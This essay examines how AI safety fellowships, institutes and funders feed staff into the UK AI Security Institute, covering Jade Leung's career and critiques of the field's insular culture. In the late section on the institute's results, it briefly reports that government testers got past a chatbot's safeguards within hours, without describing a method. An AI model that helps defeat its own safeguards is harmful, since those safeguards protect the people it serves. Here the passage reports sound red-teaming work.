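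The share who did was close to MATS's own figure. This is somewhat reassuring, because such a dataset can include people who ignore surveys. But the compiler had no formal definition of AI safety work, worked quickly and described the results as rough. GovAI's figure for its own alumni is lower, at about 60 per cent, perhaps because it counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance.

The number of alumni who count as working in AI safety can depend heavily on how the field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but finds it at odds with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. A former fellow who checks recruitment software for racial bias would count under this definition, but someone who thinks of AI safety as preventing catastrophes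 might exclude them.

The dataset also shows that 139 of the 647 people (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, seems to prepare people for other fellowships. The compiler found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, and no other pair of programmes had more. The compiler thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship instead of a job. A reader replied that some people need six months to change careers and others three, which seems fair. Nearly nine in ten fellows had not done an earlier fellowship, so the programmes mostly bring in people who are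 new to this kind of training, though many may already have met the field's ideas through a student group or an online forum.

One reader asked how many alumni work for frontier AI companies, in which roles and at which companies. The compiler could offer only an earlier estimate of about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, which left out everyone on the companies' safety teams. The total must be higher, but the published results do not show by how much. Without the numbers, a donor who thinks safety teams prevent disasters cannot count those alumni as successes, and one who thinks the teams mainly help companies sell dangerous products cannot subtract them. Even with the numbers, a donor would not know what the fellows would have done without a fellowship.

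### A department with one AI researcher

GovAI named three destinations when it described where its alumni went in 2025: Google DeepMind, the US Senate and UK AISI. UK AISI did not exist three years earlier. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth joined the British science department in June 2023 to chair a new taskforce on advanced AI, the department had only one researcher with experience of the most capable models. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April. Rajkumar later helped to draft the European code and then went to Anthropic.

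The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report 11 weeks after Hogarth's arrival. By then it had researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and CHAI, the Berkeley centre whose doctoral students more often went to companies or universities. Its partners included ARC Evals (the team that became METR), RAND and the security firm Trail of Bits. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over technology, came on secondment.

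The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, after a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. It grew quickly, as its progress reports and current website show.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | not given | 50 years |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
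| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| 2026 | over 100 technical staff | not given |

Hogarth measured progress by the team's total years of experience, a flattering method because one veteran counts for as much as several junior researchers. The growth in staff is still impressive for a government department. The Future of Humanity Institute took well over a decade to reach about 40 people.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted in its second report that the hardest part was persuading researchers to join. It could not match the companies' pay, so it appealed to people's sense of mission, and it still has to. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 in 2026, and many had turned down packages worth millions. Some called the job a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave.

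Well-known recruits helped to attract others. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth's team that it might find some good people but would perhaps never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director the following February. Hogarth's report announcing the appointment, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), invited readers who wanted to work with Irving and his colleagues to apply.

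### Jade Leung's route to Downing Street

Jade Leung has worked for an institute, a company and a government. She helped found GovAI while it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and ran its research and partnerships. She also wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance. According to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*, she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 and led its work on governing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). That work included regulation and safety procedures for future systems.

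Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023. By May 2024 she was chief technology officer of its successor, the AI Security Institute, as the institute's *Fourth progress report* announced. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, who had replaced Sunak as prime minister, also made her his AI adviser. She took over from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had left for personal reasons, and now reports to both the prime minister and the technology secretary (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She still held both jobs in May 2026.

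Jade Leung co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that called for outside scrutiny of the most capable models. Within a year she was running the technical side of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests such models, so she moved directly from proposing scrutiny to helping carry it out. GovAI's website still lists her as an affiliate and features the paper on her profile.

It is harder to say what she changed. Sunak traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. Hogarth had been building the team for months before she arrived. Britain would therefore almost certainly have had such an institute without her, and she more likely influenced which tests it runs and how.

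In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI safety body the next year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, described the British institute as a template for others. Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other countries also had such bodies, so Australia had other examples to draw on.

Her post in Downing Street also covers much more than safety. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) describes work on unlocking the benefits of AI, preparing for its effects and supporting economic growth, but does not mention catastrophic risk. She may raise that risk in private, but an adviser who wants to keep a prime minister's attention has to help with the prime minister's priorities.

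### Professors on loan, and grants in return

Some academics helped the government without giving up their university jobs. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the taskforce's first research director in September 2023 and remained an associate professor. Two years earlier, Oxford had refused to let Allan Dafoe keep his post while he worked for DeepMind. Oxford was presumably less worried about a second job in government because the government was not selling AI models.

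David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on AI alignment, had a looser connection to the taskforce. He helped plan its research before the Bletchley summit, in a role Computer Weekly described as consultative. He left after six months and returned to research and campaigning for AI safety.

Such arrangements let a government use people who would not become full-time civil servants and let a university keep its teachers. They work less well for work that needs daily management. Gal was still one of three research directors in May 2024, alongside Irving and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. UK AISI's current leadership list includes the other two but not him.

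The UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, also funds research elsewhere and says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants for outside teams around the world. It doesn't say how much of the grant money goes to universities, or how much comes from partners rather than its own budget. If most of it reaches academics, it could make a real difference to a field in which CHAI's main grant was about $2.4 million a year, and could help universities keep some of the people the institute would otherwise hire.

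The same professors may advise UK AISI and want its grants. They can stay out of decisions about their own university, but in a field this small, other experts with no connection to the applicants may be hard to find.

### How the networks work

People in this field often find jobs through someone they have worked with. A MATS mentor sees a fellow's work every week for three months, so the mentor's reference is better informed than most. Alumni also stay in an online group chat and share job openings there. In October 2023 Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join" the taskforce, and others who had used their goodwill with company leaders to support it. He had not known about many of them at the time.

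Shared offices make such contacts easier. During the 2024 MATS extension, nearly half of the 36 fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety groups use. Staff from Apollo Research gave talks there, and MATS took the fellows to visit Google DeepMind. Others worked at a similar office in Berkeley. GovAI began offering co-working space and networking events in London in 2025. A fellow who spends six months in one of these offices will hear about many jobs before anyone advertises them.

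Shared funders are a third link. Fellows on that extension had to find their own funding, which generally came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund with roots in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy could therefore pay for someone's research and later support the non-profit that hired them. This is not improper, but it meant that the grant-makers' opinion of a young researcher could affect that person's career at several points.

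That dependence is weakening. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a blog post tracing the field's funding and publications, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, after years as a "one-donor field". Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. However, new funders do not always bring in new people to judge grants. UK AISI spends public funds, but many of the people who can advise it on alignment grants built their careers on older philanthropic grants.

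### The charge of a closed culture

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks these connections do more than help people find work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), she and her colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true.

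They studied how four activities help the community to develop and survive: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction describes an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models. The student only later notices how far this one community has shaped their choices. In Ahmed's view, the community then influences companies, universities and governments because its members work in all of them.

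The account fits much of what happens at the fellowships. MATS gives people colleagues, money and a research topic at the same time, and its alumni come back as mentors. But this kind of study describes how a community works without measuring how closed it is. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more inward-looking than a field such as academic economics, where careers also depend on a few departments, referees and funders.

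In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that she began the work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums of money. Some computer science professors used grants from his fund to buy time away from teaching, without asking what he hoped to achieve. Ahmed had half expected the community to dissolve within a year, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

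The editors of the journal issue that included the study told the same podcast that contributors had reviewed one another's papers. They called this a "supportive" form of peer review for work that had struggled to get published elsewhere, sometimes because earlier reviewers had found it too negative or too general. The editors saw those objections as pressure not to discuss power. They may have been right, but their process also relied on friendly reviewers with a shared outlook, which is what worries Ahmed about AI safety.

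Other evidence supports part of her case. An analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination, mostly keep to their own field, and that the links between the two fields are fragile. This does not show which field is responsible for the separation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own institutions, but perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

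Experienced outsiders also report trouble getting into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other professions. The interviewees called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. The sample is too small to represent everyone who tried, but their complaint resembles Richard Chappell's about the Future of Humanity Institute's short contracts.

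Ahmed has since turned to journalism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objects that philanthropists pay for journalists in major newsrooms, some of whom already hold the safety community's views. She adds that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field (Hobbhahn was on the 2025 list), and that readers may mistake their opinions for a consensus among experts.

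The dataset of fellows contains a small piece of evidence on the other side. Only one of the 21 people in it from Tarbell, a programme that places journalists in newsrooms, had done another of the fellowships, though journalists can absorb a community's views without joining its training programmes.

### Replies from inside

*casebash's Shortform*, a set of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses three people who left a safety organisation and, in casebash's view, went on to speed up AI development. The commenter argues that such departures damage trust and may make donors doubt whether the organisation did more good than harm. On this view, employers need to think carefully about candidates' values, even when the candidates are technically excellent.

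This worry is sensible when people will see confidential research or unreleased models, but it is a much less convincing reason to prefer candidates who agree about when superintelligence will arrive or how much distant generations matter. An employer can ask whether candidates will keep secrets and take safety seriously without asking whether they are effective altruists. If it also requires them to share those views, it will probably turn away the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

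The community may also be less uniform than Ahmed's account suggests. She says she kept meeting people who liked the community but did not accept all of its ideas. About half of MATS's fellows come from outside the United States. Her study took shape before governments began hiring in large numbers, and UK AISI now also recruits from the intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

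### Experts who know each other

The British government had little choice about where to recruit in 2023. Few people had tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and almost all of them worked for AI companies, a handful of institutes, or university groups close to both. If the government had refused to hire from these places, it would have had to spend years training its own experts while relying on the companies' assurances.

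The results have been good. The institute's staff have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days later. The institute has also shown no obvious favour to OpenAI, Leung's former employer. One of its teams got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

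Conflicts of interest remain, and some are easier to remove than others. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares after he joined the government, which has probably cost him a lot of money. Civil service rules can delay or restrict a departing official's move to a company, but they cannot stop a young tester from wondering which companies might later offer a job. UK AISI also keeps much of its work private, so outsiders cannot check whether its staff have been equally strict with every company.

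Conflicts of interest between institutes get less attention because no company is involved. The report that announced the taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals also announced that Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, had joined the taskforce's advisory board. It said that all appointments would follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest, but did not say whether he had any part in choosing partners. UK AISI later became one of METR's donors. Hardly anyone else did the kind of work ARC Evals did, which made it an obvious choice and made a conflict of this kind hard to avoid.

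Narrow recruitment may be the more serious problem, because disclosure does not fix it. If the designers of a test, its reviewers and the officials who read the results all trained in the same few places, they may overlook the same things. The taskforce seems to have understood this at first. In October 2023 it announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, together with Leung. By February Hogarth had written that Chowdhury and the institute would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Summerfield, who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, took charge of the research on AI's effects on society.

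Personal connections also have limits when governments disagree. Leung and Irving had both worked for OpenAI, but that gave Britain no right to see the company's later models. UK AISI sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and reports suggested that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.
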